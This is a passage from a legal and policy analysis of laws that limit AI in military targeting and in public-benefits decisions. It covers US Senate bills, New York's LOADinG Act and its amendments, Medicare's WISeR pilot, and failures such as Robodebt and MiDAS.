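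This brings accuracy back into a bill whose sponsor defends human control regardless of AI's merits. The test is also demanding, because the armed forces may have no documented human error rate for many tasks and would have to measure one first. If trained crews erred in one engagement out of a hundred, testers would need about 300 trials without an error to be 95 percent confident that the machine was no worse. The standard of comparison is weak, however, because a machine that faithfully carries out a reckless plan produces no result "inconsistent with commander intent". Deaths that the commander expected and accepted would therefore not count as errors.

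The bill by Senators Coons and Reed would allow more. Its summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), describes a framework that scales human oversight to the risk of the system. Operators would need a manual override until AI systems reach "a reliability threshold comparable to manned systems". The summary does not specify who would decide when a system had reached that threshold. Like Slotkin's waiver, this provision would relax the rules once a system performs well enough. Under Gillibrand's ban, a weapon outside her exceptions would need a vote in Congress however accurate it is.

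The Senate committee's draft, which borrows from Coons and Reed, would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law. It would also bar lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted by Bloomberg Tax.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The phrase comes from the directive, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise such judgment over the use of force. The directive's glossary defines "failure" and "operator" but not human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the 2023 revision kept the phrase from the 2012 text and missed a chance to clarify it. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, explained that a change would have been significant because the phrase has been a central part of the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

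The United States has defended the vagueness as deliberate. In a 2016 statement to the UN, according to Just Security, American diplomats argued that the right level of judgment varies with the environment in which a weapon operates. This is sensible, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and the ship could be sunk if an officer had to approve each shot. The captain exercises judgment earlier, by deciding to switch the gun on in waters where no friendly or civilian aircraft are flying.

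But the same reasoning could cover a drone that an officer sends to search a city for a week, since there too a person chose the place and time and a machine chose the target. The phrase sets no minimum. An autonomous weapon by definition picks its own targets, so under the directive "appropriate" can mean no human judgment about the particular target at all. Senior officials applying an internal policy can make the word more specific when they review a weapon, but a statute that uses it leaves its meaning to the department the statute is supposed to bind. Slotkin's bill and the committee's draft both have this problem, because they ban only what the Pentagon itself considers inappropriate.

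The committee's draft, as Liang describes it, tries to make the phrase more concrete by requiring that operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that it supply them with adequate monitoring data. These are mostly equipment features that make it possible for a person to intervene, but they don't show that anyone thought about the target.

The draft also requires that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Senator Mark Kelly promoted that phrase in the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) and in a provision of the defence bill, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Assigning responsibility helps investigators determine whom to blame, but it can also place the blame on a commander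 who had no real chance to exercise judgment.

Schiff's bill is firmer, requiring a "designated commander" to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" and holding that officer accountable regardless of how much AI contributed to the engagement. But it undermines this requirement by defining the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the system. That could be a general in charge of a whole region, who cannot examine individual targets. The bill should have named the officer who orders the attack.

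A drafter can write a precise rule by requiring a person to choose each target and listing exceptions for missile defence and similar cases, roughly as Gillibrand's bill does. Every omission from the list then becomes a legal problem, as the clause on surface-to-air missiles shows. A vague standard needs no list, but nobody outside the Pentagon can say with confidence when a commander has breached it. The precise rule seems better for offensive weapons, because Congress can see and fix an omission.

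### A thousand targets a day

Suppose targeting software combines satellite images, intercepted signals and intelligence files to produce a ranked list of a thousand targets a day. An officer looks at each one and approves it, and aircraft then drop guided bombs on the coordinates. If one officer at a time is on duty around the clock, each target gets about 86 seconds, or about 14 minutes if ten officers work at once.

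The bans on autonomous weapons do not cover this arrangement. The bomb is at most semi-autonomous, because it goes only where an operator sent it. The software is arguably not a weapon, and the directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". Even if the software counted as part of a weapon, the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to cue targets to an operator and rank selected targets. The officer's approval counts as selecting the target, and the definition sets no minimum time for it.

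CSIS argues that AI software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system, and that the definition should change to include it. The change would bring such software under the directive's rules on design and testing. The officer's case would still not breach a ban on autonomous weapons, because such a ban applies to systems that select and engage targets without further human intervention, and in this case a person intervenes a thousand times a day. Because Schiff's definition uses "or", software that counted as a weapon system and identified targets alone would be autonomous under his bill, but the bill would only regulate it.

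The other bills do little more. Gillibrand's bill lists "target recommendation for lethal operations" among the high-consequence uses that need a senior official's approval, but it also states that AI may support prioritisation and recommendations. It sets no limit on how many recommendations one officer may approve in an hour. Slotkin's clause on lethal force applies only to autonomous weapons. The committee's draft has the best chance of applying to the case, since its rule on lethal force appears to cover AI in general as well as autonomous weapons. A lawyer would still have to argue that 86 seconds does not allow an "appropriate" level of judgment, a term the draft does not define. Schiff's bill mentions the problem, but it provides only that testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. Making this part of the testing mandatory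 would have been more useful.

The problem stopped being hypothetical in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped the armed forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

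The cause of the Minab strike is disputed. American officials cited in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Maven reportedly ran on Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026).

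If a human did make the final decision, none of the bans on autonomous weapons in these texts would have applied to the strike. It is less clear whether any function ban would have prevented it. If the intelligence was out of date, officers working without AI could have bombed the school too, but they would have worked more slowly, leaving more time for someone to check the age of an image or act on a warning. The reports are stronger evidence for a rule about pace and checking than for a ban on the software.

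A law could cover the thousand-target case by restricting the decision to attack instead of the weapon. For instance, it could forbid an attack unless an officer has confirmed the target from evidence other than the software's recommendation and has checked how old that evidence is. The Pentagon would object that this slows its forces against an enemy who accepts no such limit, and that a delay can lead to deaths on its own side. That objection is strongest when the target is a missile launcher about to fire, and much weaker when it is a building that will still be there in an hour.

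### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Contracts can also restrict what the armed forces do with AI, and in early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over such restrictions. The Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring vendors to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's terms included safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, and the company refused to remove them. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

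The case for the Pentagon's policy is that law should set the limits on military force, and that elected officials and courts should interpret that law, not suppliers, because a private company answers to its owners. If each vendor wrote its own rules of engagement, a commander would have to know which model ran in which system before giving an order, and a company could change its terms during a war. The Pentagon also had its own restraints. Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the armed forces do not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report to the contrary, although the department has not said so directly.

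The first argument for Anthropic's position is that the law forbids little. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the directive lets officials approve them, so "any lawful use" includes a use that the company had ruled out. An internal policy is a weak substitute for a ban because the department can rewrite it, and within months the President ordered it to do so. A company also knows how its model fails and can reasonably refuse work it thinks the model is unfit for. Anthropic's argument is somewhat weaker if the government can punish the refusal, though being able to buy from another company would also weaken the Pentagon's argument.

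Anthropic's contractual safeguard, like the senators' drafts, applied to fully autonomous weapons. Neither covers targeting software whose recommendations a person approves, and Claude was reportedly running in Maven while the two sides argued. The dispute helped bring the subject before Congress. Slotkin introduced her bill on March 17, and Bloomberg Tax linked the committee's draft to fears raised by the dispute.

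### Treaty talks at the United Nations

In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on weapons such as mines and incendiaries, called for a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which was still working on a draft text in 2025. In 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security, writing after Trump's June 2026 memorandum, found that the talks had made modest progress but had not met their core goals, partly because governments disagree about what a lethal autonomous weapon is. The American view that the right amount of human judgment depends on the circumstances complicates talks on the definition, because it is hard to turn into a prohibition that every party would read the same way.

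## Benefits denial

The weapons texts mostly regulate a type of equipment, whereas New York's LOADinG Act of December 2024 was written around the work of state agencies, including delivering housing aid, cash assistance and unemployment benefits. Its protections for applicants never took effect. The main remaining restriction protects the jobs of public employees, including those who handle applications.

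### What the act required

The main rule is in section 402 of the New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023). It barred a state agency, and anyone acting on its behalf, from using an automated decision-making system in certain functions unless the system was under "continued and operational meaningful human review". The rule applied to any function that:

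- (a) is related to the delivery of a public assistance benefit;
- (b) will have a material impact on a person's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare; or
- (c) affects a right that a statute or a constitution gives someone.

The main problem with the invented housing clause is that an agency could claim that placing a family 9,000th on a waiting list was not a denial. Paragraph (a) avoids this problem because ranking applicants is clearly related to delivering the benefit. Section 402 also covered systems that agencies used "directly or indirectly", so an agency would have struggled to argue that its software only gave advice.

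However, section 402 allowed automated decision-making with meaningful human review, a weaker condition than it sounds. The act defined such review as "review, oversight and control of the automated decision-making process" by trained people with authority to change the outcome. This required them to review the process, but not necessarily each decision. The definition also mentioned decisions "recommended or made" by the system, so the drafters accepted that some systems would make decisions themselves. An agency could plausibly have complied by having a trained supervisor check a sample of cases each week, in which case a family whose refusal was not in the sample would have received a decision made by the system alone.

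The act also required an impact assessment before an agency used a system, and another at least every two years. The agency had to test for accuracy, bias and security risks, send the result to the governor and legislative leaders 30 days before using the system, and publish it. If the assessment found "discriminatory or biased outcomes", the agency had to stop using the system and any information it had produced. The act set no threshold for bias, and most systems treat some groups at least slightly differently. Since the agency carried out or commissioned the assessment, an official who wanted to keep the software had a strong reason not to find bias. The act included no fine and gave applicants no right to sue.

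### The definition of the software

The act covered software that uses algorithms, computational models or AI techniques "to automate, support, or replace human decision-making". The word "support" extends the definition to programs that assist a decision, such as one that gives a caseworker a score. The definition's examples are systems that apply predefined rules or machine learning to data and produce conclusions or predictions "without meaningful human discretion".

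An agency could have used that last phrase to make a weak argument that the examples show what the legislature had in mind, so the act does not cover a program that a caseworker is free to ignore. The agency would then not have to provide human review, because the caseworker already had discretion on paper, and nobody would check whether the caseworker had the training the act required of a reviewer. The argument is weak because the examples follow the words "shall include, without limitation", and because it leaves "support" with almost nothing to cover. The phrase was still a needless risk, and the drafters left the examples out when they rewrote the definition in 2025.

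The act excluded spreadsheets, calculators, email and tools for internal management, such as ordering office supplies. The exclusion ends with the words "and that do not materially affect" people's rights or benefits. This limit could apply to the whole list or only to the management tools, though the plural verb "do" suggests the whole list. If so, the act would still have covered a spreadsheet used to cut people's benefits.

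### Food aid, Medicaid and the counties

The definition of "public assistance benefit" lists cash assistance, child care, housing aid and unemployment benefits, among others, but excludes "any federal program that is administered by the federal government or the state". Read broadly, this exclusion removes much of what the list includes. Food aid fits the exclusion because the federal government pays for the benefits and sets the rules while states decide who qualifies. Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, is harder to classify because each state designs and partly funds its own plan under federal rules. Even unemployment benefits, which the definition lists, depend on a joint federal and state program.

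However, the exclusion narrows only paragraph (a). Refusing someone food aid clearly has a material impact on their welfare, which paragraph (b) covers, and affects a statutory right, which paragraph (c) covers. A state lawyer would reply that the legislature cannot have meant to exclude federal programmes in one place and let them back in a few lines later. The applicant could answer that the exclusion is part of the definition of a single term, which (b) and (c) do not use. The applicant has the better argument, but a family that lost its food aid would have needed a court to settle the question. If the drafters wanted to exclude federal programmes, they should have written the exclusion into section 402 itself.

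The act also left out the legislature and the courts. Excluding the courts matters little for benefits, since a New Yorker who contests a refusal normally goes first to a hearing officer in the executive branch. The omission of counties matters more. County offices handle most applications for food aid and cash assistance in New York, and a county could have argued that it was not a "state agency". The applicant's best answer would have been that the county was acting on a state agency's behalf.

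### Four enactments

New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will change it afterwards. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) describes these "chapter amendments" as changes that lawmakers negotiate with Governor Kathy Hochul to win her signature. According to the Manhattan Institute, she has amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, roughly twice her predecessor's rate.

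Hochul signed the LOADinG Act on December 21, 2024, a year before the review rule was due to start. Days later, Bloomberg Law's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024) reported that she had struck a last-minute deal under which the worker protections would expire in 2028 and agencies would not have to test how their systems might undermine civil liberties.

The governor signed the amending bill, S. 822, on February 14, 2025, according to the newsletter Byte Back. The copy published by the New York State Senate strikes out the review rule and the definitions of meaningful human review and public assistance benefit, so the law no longer required anyone to check an automated refusal of housing aid. The bill instead required agencies to list on their websites the tools they used for employment decisions such as hiring, pay and dismissal, and required the state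 to keep an inventory of AI systems.

In December 2025 Hochul signed an expansion, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025), which brought back impact assessments and applied them to counties, cities and school districts as well as the state. The Manhattan Institute records human review as "partially restored" at this point, but the text does not support this. Section 503 required assessments for tools "permitted under" section 502 with continued and operational human review, but section 502 only requires agencies to publish a list of their tools and does not permit or forbid anything. The drafters seem to have copied the sentence from the 2024 act without copying the rule it referred to. An agency whose tool had no human review could have argued that it owed no assessment.

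A second chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026), repealed the assessment rules in February 2026, before they were due to start that December. New York has enacted a real duty of human review only once, and this was the second time it had enacted and then repealed impact assessments.

| Enactment | Human review | Impact assessments | Ban on moving employees' duties to machines |
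|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Condition of use, from December 2025 | Required, from December 2025 | State employees; existing and future duties |
| February 2025 | Repealed | Repealed | State employees; existing duties only, until July 2028 |
| December 2025 | Mentioned but not required | Required of all government agencies, from December 2026 | Extended to schools and public universities |
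| February 2026 | Mention repealed | Repealed | Extended to counties, cities, towns and villages |

### The job clause

The provision that survived every round of changes protects public employees. The use of AI must not lead to the dismissal or displacement of an employee, or to shorter hours or lower pay. An agency also may not give an AI system any duty "currently performed" by its employees. According to the Manhattan Institute, this protection was added to the bill three days before the legislature passed it in June 2024. The version in the Civil Service Law expires on July 1, 2028. The 2026 amendment sets the same end date for the 2025 act but gives none for the clauses it adds on the state and city universities, so it is unclear whether those clauses expire.

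The job clause works as a partial function ban. If caseworkers now decide who gets housing aid, the agency may not hand that decision to an AI system, however accurate the system is. But the clause offers no protection where software was already making the decision, because no employee has a duty to transfer. *New York automation bill would limit state agency use of AI* (Quinlan, 2024) reported that, according to the sponsor's office, state agencies already used automated systems to award public benefits, issue driver's licences and review taxes.

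The clause also covers less software than the original act. The 2024 definition included programs that apply predefined rules, while the current definition of an AI system excludes "basic automation" and simple rule-based systems. An agency may therefore be able to transfer a caseworker's duty to a crude rule-based program, the kind behind some earlier benefit failures, but not to a machine-learning system, even one that makes fewer mistakes.

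The clause covers only systems that may directly affect the public, and a caseworker who uses AI to search a file has not obviously transferred a duty to the AI. The Manhattan Institute overstates the clause's reach when it argues that the clause stops AI from doing almost any task civil servants now perform and prevents almost any gain in productivity, though it accepts that a drafting assistant might fall outside the clause.

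Its argument about uncertainty is stronger. No court has interpreted "displacement", and a manager who misjudges its meaning faces a labour complaint, so cautious managers will avoid AI in casework. The Institute has found no formal dispute under the law so far, but in September 2025 a union filed a complaint under ordinary bargaining law against the Nassau County District Attorney's Office, alleging that automated systems had taken over case-input work.

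The Institute believes the clause prevents an agency from automating the work of employees who retire. Union sources in Paul's *Protecting CUNY jobs from AI*, an article from the City University of New York's staff union, say employers could still cut staff through attrition. The history of the text supports the union sources. The 2024 act also barred the transfer of "future duties and functions ordinarily performed by employees", which would have covered a retired clerk's work, but the February 2025 amendment deleted those words. Once nobody does the clerk's job, it is hard to call it a duty that employees "currently" perform.

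The unions have been open about wanting to protect jobs. CSEA (2025), a civil service union, told members that the expansion meant "workers aren't replaced by these new technologies". The Empire Center, an Albany think tank, called the original act an early Christmas present for the unions. It noted that the state's clerical workforce fell from about 43,400 in 1988 to about 14,700 in 2023 as technology changed, and that some of these changes benefited the public. Automated tolling, for example, replaced some 2,000 toll collectors but shortened journeys and improved air quality.

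Unions also make a case on behalf of the public. NYSUT (2025), the state teachers' union, argued in a memo that human decisions must come before automation when public employees' choices could alter people's lives. Luke Waltzer, who directs a teaching centre at the City University, told Paul that decisions should be "made by people who can justify those decisions". Job protection supports this to some extent, because an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers has nobody left to review the software, and an employee whose job is secure can more easily disagree with it. But applicants have no obvious way to enforce the clause, and it does not require the employee to read the file.

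Some supporters also seem to have misunderstood what the law still contained. The NYSUT memo says the February 2025 amendment requires continued human review, but the amendment removed that requirement. Paul's article, published after the second repeal, describes impact assessments as mandatory.

### Banning refusals or banning decisions

The original review rule and the job clause both treat approvals and refusals alike. An agency that let AI approve applications would breach the job clause if employees approve them now. Other drafters, as in California's SB 1248, restrict only adverse decisions and allow automated approvals. Applicants rarely need protection from an approval, and software could pay a clearly eligible family within minutes while officials work on the doubtful cases.

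A law that lets software approve applications but not refuse them changes the mix of applications that officials review. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications, 8,000 of them from eligible people. The software approves 90 percent of the eligible applications and wrongly approves 5 percent of the rest, for 7,300 approvals in total. Officials review the other 2,700, of which 1,900 come from ineligible people and 800 from eligible ones. Refusal is correct for about 70 percent of these files, compared with 20 percent of all applications.

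An officer who works through this pile will soon expect to refuse. The 800 eligible applicants are those whose eligibility the software found hard to recognise, perhaps because of missing records or an unusual family situation. An office could weaken the officer's expectation by mixing in some unmarked applications that the software would have approved. Officers would read some files unnecessarily, but they could no longer assume that every file had failed a test.

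The drafter must also decide what counts as a refusal. If a disabled person asks for 30 hours of home care a week and the software approves 20, the agency may record this as an approval. A mistaken approval can harm the recipient later if the agency demands the money back. An application can also wait for months without being refused, leaving the applicant without the benefit. A ban on machine refusals should therefore cover partial awards and demands for repayment, and should set a deadline after which an unanswered application counts as refused.

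With those additions, a ban on automated refusals seems better for most benefits than a ban on all automated decisions, which would make every eligible applicant wait for an official. It works less well where an approval can harm someone else, such as when an agency licenses a nursing home.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people over 65, has been testing this split since January 1, 2026. Its WISeR pilot covers six states and runs until the end of 2031. It applies to services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulators and some skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can ask for approval before treatment (prior authorisation) or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment. Private technology companies review the requests and claims.

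The *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lets participating companies use AI to approve a coverage request, but a clinician with relevant expertise "must review every non-affirmation determination", meaning every refusal. Some state laws on private health insurers make a similar distinction. To support the use of AI, CMS cites a Massachusetts insurer's pilot tool for hip and knee procedures, which could process 88 percent of requests in real time.

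CMS has described the clinician's role in two ways. In a press release, CMS (2025) promised that "licensed clinicians, not machines" would make the final decision to deny coverage. The request for applications requires only that a clinician review a determination, which software may already have drafted, and the sentence requiring the review sets no minimum time for it. CMS's summary of the data it may collect mentions denials and later reversals, but not how often clinicians overrule the software before a denial is issued. That figure would be the most useful for telling whether clinicians make the decisions themselves or just sign off on the software's.

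This is more important because CMS gives the companies a share of the savings when Medicare does not pay. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims receive the cost of the review, whatever the result. The American Medical Association warned that giving companies a share of the savings could lead them to refuse necessary care, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's auditor.

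CMS has added some measures to discourage wrongful refusals. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and inaccurate refusals lower its quality score and its pay. According to a question-and-answer sheet posted by Warren County, New Jersey, companies also pay to process resubmitted requests, which doctors may send without limit. These measures work best when doctors and patients persist, because a company loses nothing when a patient gives up after the first refusal.

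GAO concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over these claims from the usual contractors to the companies. The contractor still formally denies the claim, but it must follow the company's finding. The person whose judgment decides the claim therefore works for a company that earns more when Medicare pays less. GAO acknowledged the clinician requirement and said the effect on coverage was still unclear. It rejected the health department's arguments that the pilot did not change anyone's rights and that the department's notice was guidance it did not have to submit to Congress.

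The early evidence points more to delays than to wrongful refusals by machines. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for documents about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) uses about 1,000 pages of them to describe widespread delays, denials and reports of patient harm. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces more than 800 further pages that the group has since published. Doctors and patients also described the pilot as "horrendous" in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026).

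CMS's letters to its contractors are more specific. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes the main ones. In February, the New Jersey company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although it was supposed to issue an initial decision within three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters at all. CMS told the Washington company that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed a rushed start and said they had largely fixed the problems.

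As Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. They also do not show whether software or clinicians caused the suspect refusals. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks. The clinician rule does not apply to these delays because an unanswered request is not a refusal.

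### Attempts to stop the pilot

Members of Congress have tried to end WISeR in two ways, and neither is a function ban. GAO's decision let opponents use the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel an agency's rule by resolution. In the resolution, Congress simply "disapproves" the rule that set up the pilot (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). The Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking it up in July. The second attempt was a bar on spending federal money on WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare, which the House Appropriations Committee approved in June. The bill containing the bar stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead expires on December 11, so opponents could try to put the bar into its replacement.

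Either measure would have removed the human reviewers and the savings-based pay along with the AI, and neither would have applied to the private insurance plans that many Medicare patients use. The resolution also would not have stopped CMS from using AI to refuse other kinds of claims. A narrower law could keep the automated approvals, require a clinician to decide each refusal from the patient's records, and forbid paying the reviewing company according to how much care it refuses. The pay rule is probably the most valuable of these, because a clinician who reviews every refusal can still work for a company that profits from them.

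## Which software is covered

As New York's job clause shows, a law's definition of AI can leave out simple programs that follow fixed rules. Definitions vary a lot from law to law, and the easiest way to compare them is to apply each one to the same programs. Imagine a benefits office that uses four:

- The averaging program takes a person's yearly income from tax records, spreads it evenly over the year and works out whether the office overpaid them.
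- The points score adds up points that officials have assigned to certain facts, such as ten for a disability and five for each child, and ranks applicants by their totals.
- The risk model has learned from past cases to estimate how likely a claim is to be fraudulent.
- The chatbot drafts a refusal letter once a caseworker has decided to refuse.

### New York's "artificial intelligence system"

The job clause takes its definition from a law about the state's public list of AI systems, the New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory*. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions and that may "directly impact the public". Its examples are machine learning, large language models and computer vision. It excludes "basic calculations, basic automation" and rule-based systems whose "predefined triggers" automatically start "predetermined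 actions". The law's example is If This Then That, the kind of automation people set up to save every email attachment to a folder.

The averaging program falls outside the definition because dividing a yearly figure by 26 is a basic calculation. The points score probably does too, since adding up points is also a basic calculation, though it doesn't quite match the exclusion for rule-based systems because it starts no action by itself. The risk model is covered because the law names machine learning and lists decisions on eligibility for benefits among the activities that affect the public.

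It is harder to tell whether the law covers the chatbot. The law lists large language models as examples, but the use of the system must also control, materially affect or "meaningfully influence" an outcome. A letter the chatbot writes after the decision does none of these. If the caseworker instead gives the chatbot the file and asks for reasons to refuse, the draft could easily influence her decision. The Manhattan Institute expects cautious agency lawyers to treat AI-drafted benefits letters as covered.

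Agencies also classify their own software, because they submit the entries for the public list. If an agency considers a program basic automation, it leaves the program off the list, so outsiders have no entry to dispute.

The December 2025 expansion of the law would have narrowed the gap by protecting employees from "automated decision-making tools", a category about as wide as the original LOADinG Act's, as well as from AI systems. The February 2026 amendment, as printed by the New York State Senate, removed the references to these tools throughout.

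### Failures that a narrow definition misses

New York's exclusion almost exactly fits the software behind one of the worst failures of automated welfare administration. Australia's debt-recovery scheme, now known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and worked like the averaging program. Software compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with the yearly figure their employers had given the tax office. If the two did not match, the agency asked the person to explain. If the person did not reply or could not explain the difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over two-week periods, recalculated the benefit and raised a debt.

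Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The software spreads her A$13,000 in earnings evenly across the year, as A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified income test that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, it calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 over 13 fortnights. She owes nothing, because she earned nothing while she was claiming. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) points out that anyone who has worked a casual job could have spotted the mistake.

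Before the scheme, officers examined the file and could ask employers for the facts before raising a debt. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the figure themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, according to the Royal Commission's report, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme and recovered about A$751 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The judge called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" and noted many documented cases of deaths connected to a debt. In June 2026 he approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of a 2021 settlement of about A$112 million.

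A ban that used New York's definition would not have applied to Robodebt. The Royal Commission, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described coded rules that could take only certain fixed actions and that stayed in place until a person changed them. This closely matches New York's exclusion, with an unexplained mismatch as the predefined trigger and a debt notice as the predetermined action. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun likewise calls Robodebt "not technically an AI system".

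There is a reasonable case for leaving rule-based software out. People wrote the rules, so they can read and correct them, whereas even the makers of a trained model may not know why it produced a given output. The Royal Commission warned that more sophisticated AI could do greater damage, partly because it would be harder to find where a failure began.

But being able to read the rule did not help in Australia, because inspection makes a rule safer only if someone with the power to stop it wants to look. The Royal Commission found that the department's own pilot had indicated that debts would probably be inaccurate in 60 percent of the planned cases. Tribunals repeatedly rejected the averaging method, and the government received legal advice that it was unlawful, but the scheme still ran for more than four years.

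Michigan's unemployment agency automated its fraud findings in October 2013 with a system called MiDAS. By mid-2015 the system had flagged 53,633 cases, and a state review of some of them found it wrong 93 percent of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That rate may not hold for the unreviewed cases. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) puts the number of people wrongly accused at more than 34,000. A news report in the AI Incident Database says the state acknowledged that the system, which ran without human supervision, had accused about 40,000. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement after the people affected had waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

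New York's definition would cover MiDAS if the program had learned from past fraud cases, but the exclusion would probably apply if it matched records using rules that programmers had written. A falsely accused worker couldn't have told which method the program used, and the accusation did the same harm either way.

The Arkansas case raises the same difficulty. In 2016 the state hired a software company to build an algorithm to assess how much care disabled people needed at home. The algorithm cut one amputee's hours because the patient had no "foot problems", according to The Regulatory Review's *AI as 'Arbitrary' Intelligence*. It appears to have followed a rule that counted a missing foot as a foot without problems. If so, a vendor could describe the program as rule-based automation, and a New York-style ban would not apply to it.

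### The federal definition

Most of New York's wording comes from a federal definition in *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 15 U.S.C. 9401, which has no list of exclusions. The federal definition describes AI as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by humans. It adds that AI systems take in inputs to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to produce options.

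Whether the definition covers Robodebt's averaging program depends on whether the second sentence sets conditions or only describes what AI systems typically do. If it sets conditions, the program is not AI, because it builds no model. If it only describes, the first sentence is enough, and it covers the program, which made decisions. The same section defines machine learning as one application of AI, in which systems improve "without being explicitly programmed". This gives the wider reading some support, because it implies that other AI is explicitly programmed. An agency would still have a good argument for the narrow reading, since the second sentence has little purpose unless it limits the first.

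On the narrow reading, whether the points score counts as AI depends on how the points were chosen, so one office could be using AI while another with an identical score sheet is not. If officials gave ten points for a disability because that seemed fair to them, the score is not AI, because no automated analysis took place. If a statistician ran ten years of past cases through a computer and found that ten was the best weight, the score is AI, because a machine abstracted data into a model.

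The risk model satisfies both sentences. The chatbot probably does too, because of the word "can". It can make recommendations even when the office uses it only to write letters. The federal definition depends on what the system can do, while New York's also depends on what the agency does with it. A ban that used only the federal definition would therefore have to specify which uses of the chatbot it forbids, or officials could reasonably fear that using it to check a letter's grammar was illegal.

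### Virginia's definition

In the Code of Virginia, the law on criminal justice covers "any machine-based system or algorithm", including "decision support systems", but the system must "analyze data and generate recommendations or predictions". This requirement may exclude some of the four programs.

If a benefits law copied this definition, the points score and the risk model would clearly count. The averaging program would count if it sent a suggested debt to an officer for approval, because that is a recommendation. It might not count if it issued the debt notice itself, because a decision is not literally a recommendation or a prediction. The federal definition avoids this gap by including "decisions", a word Virginia's drafters could have added. The gap matters less in Virginia because its rule that a person must decide does not use the defined term. The chatbot would probably not count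 unless the caseworker asked it whether to refuse.

Virginia's definition can also be too broad. It is unclear whether "machine-based" applies to "algorithm". If it doesn't, the definition could cover a paper worksheet that turns a defendant's record into a suggested sentence, since that is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. A probation officer's spreadsheet that sorts clients by missed appointments and highlights those who missed the most is a decision support system.

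### Keeping spreadsheets out

Another New York bill, on the New York State Senate's website, covers more software than Virginia does. It defines an "automated system" as any system, software or process that affects residents and uses computation to do almost anything, including aiding a decision or collecting data. This definition covers all four programs and the office's appointment calendar.

An overly broad definition of covered software causes more problems in a law that bans AI from certain decisions than in one that only requires disclosure. Agencies can list thousands of spreadsheets on a website, though the work is tedious. But if the law forbids using any covered system when refusing an application, a caseworker could not look up the applicant's address in a spreadsheet, and agencies would either stop work or ignore the law. The problems are much smaller if the law bans only decisions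 that software makes alone, because spreadsheets are seldom used that way.

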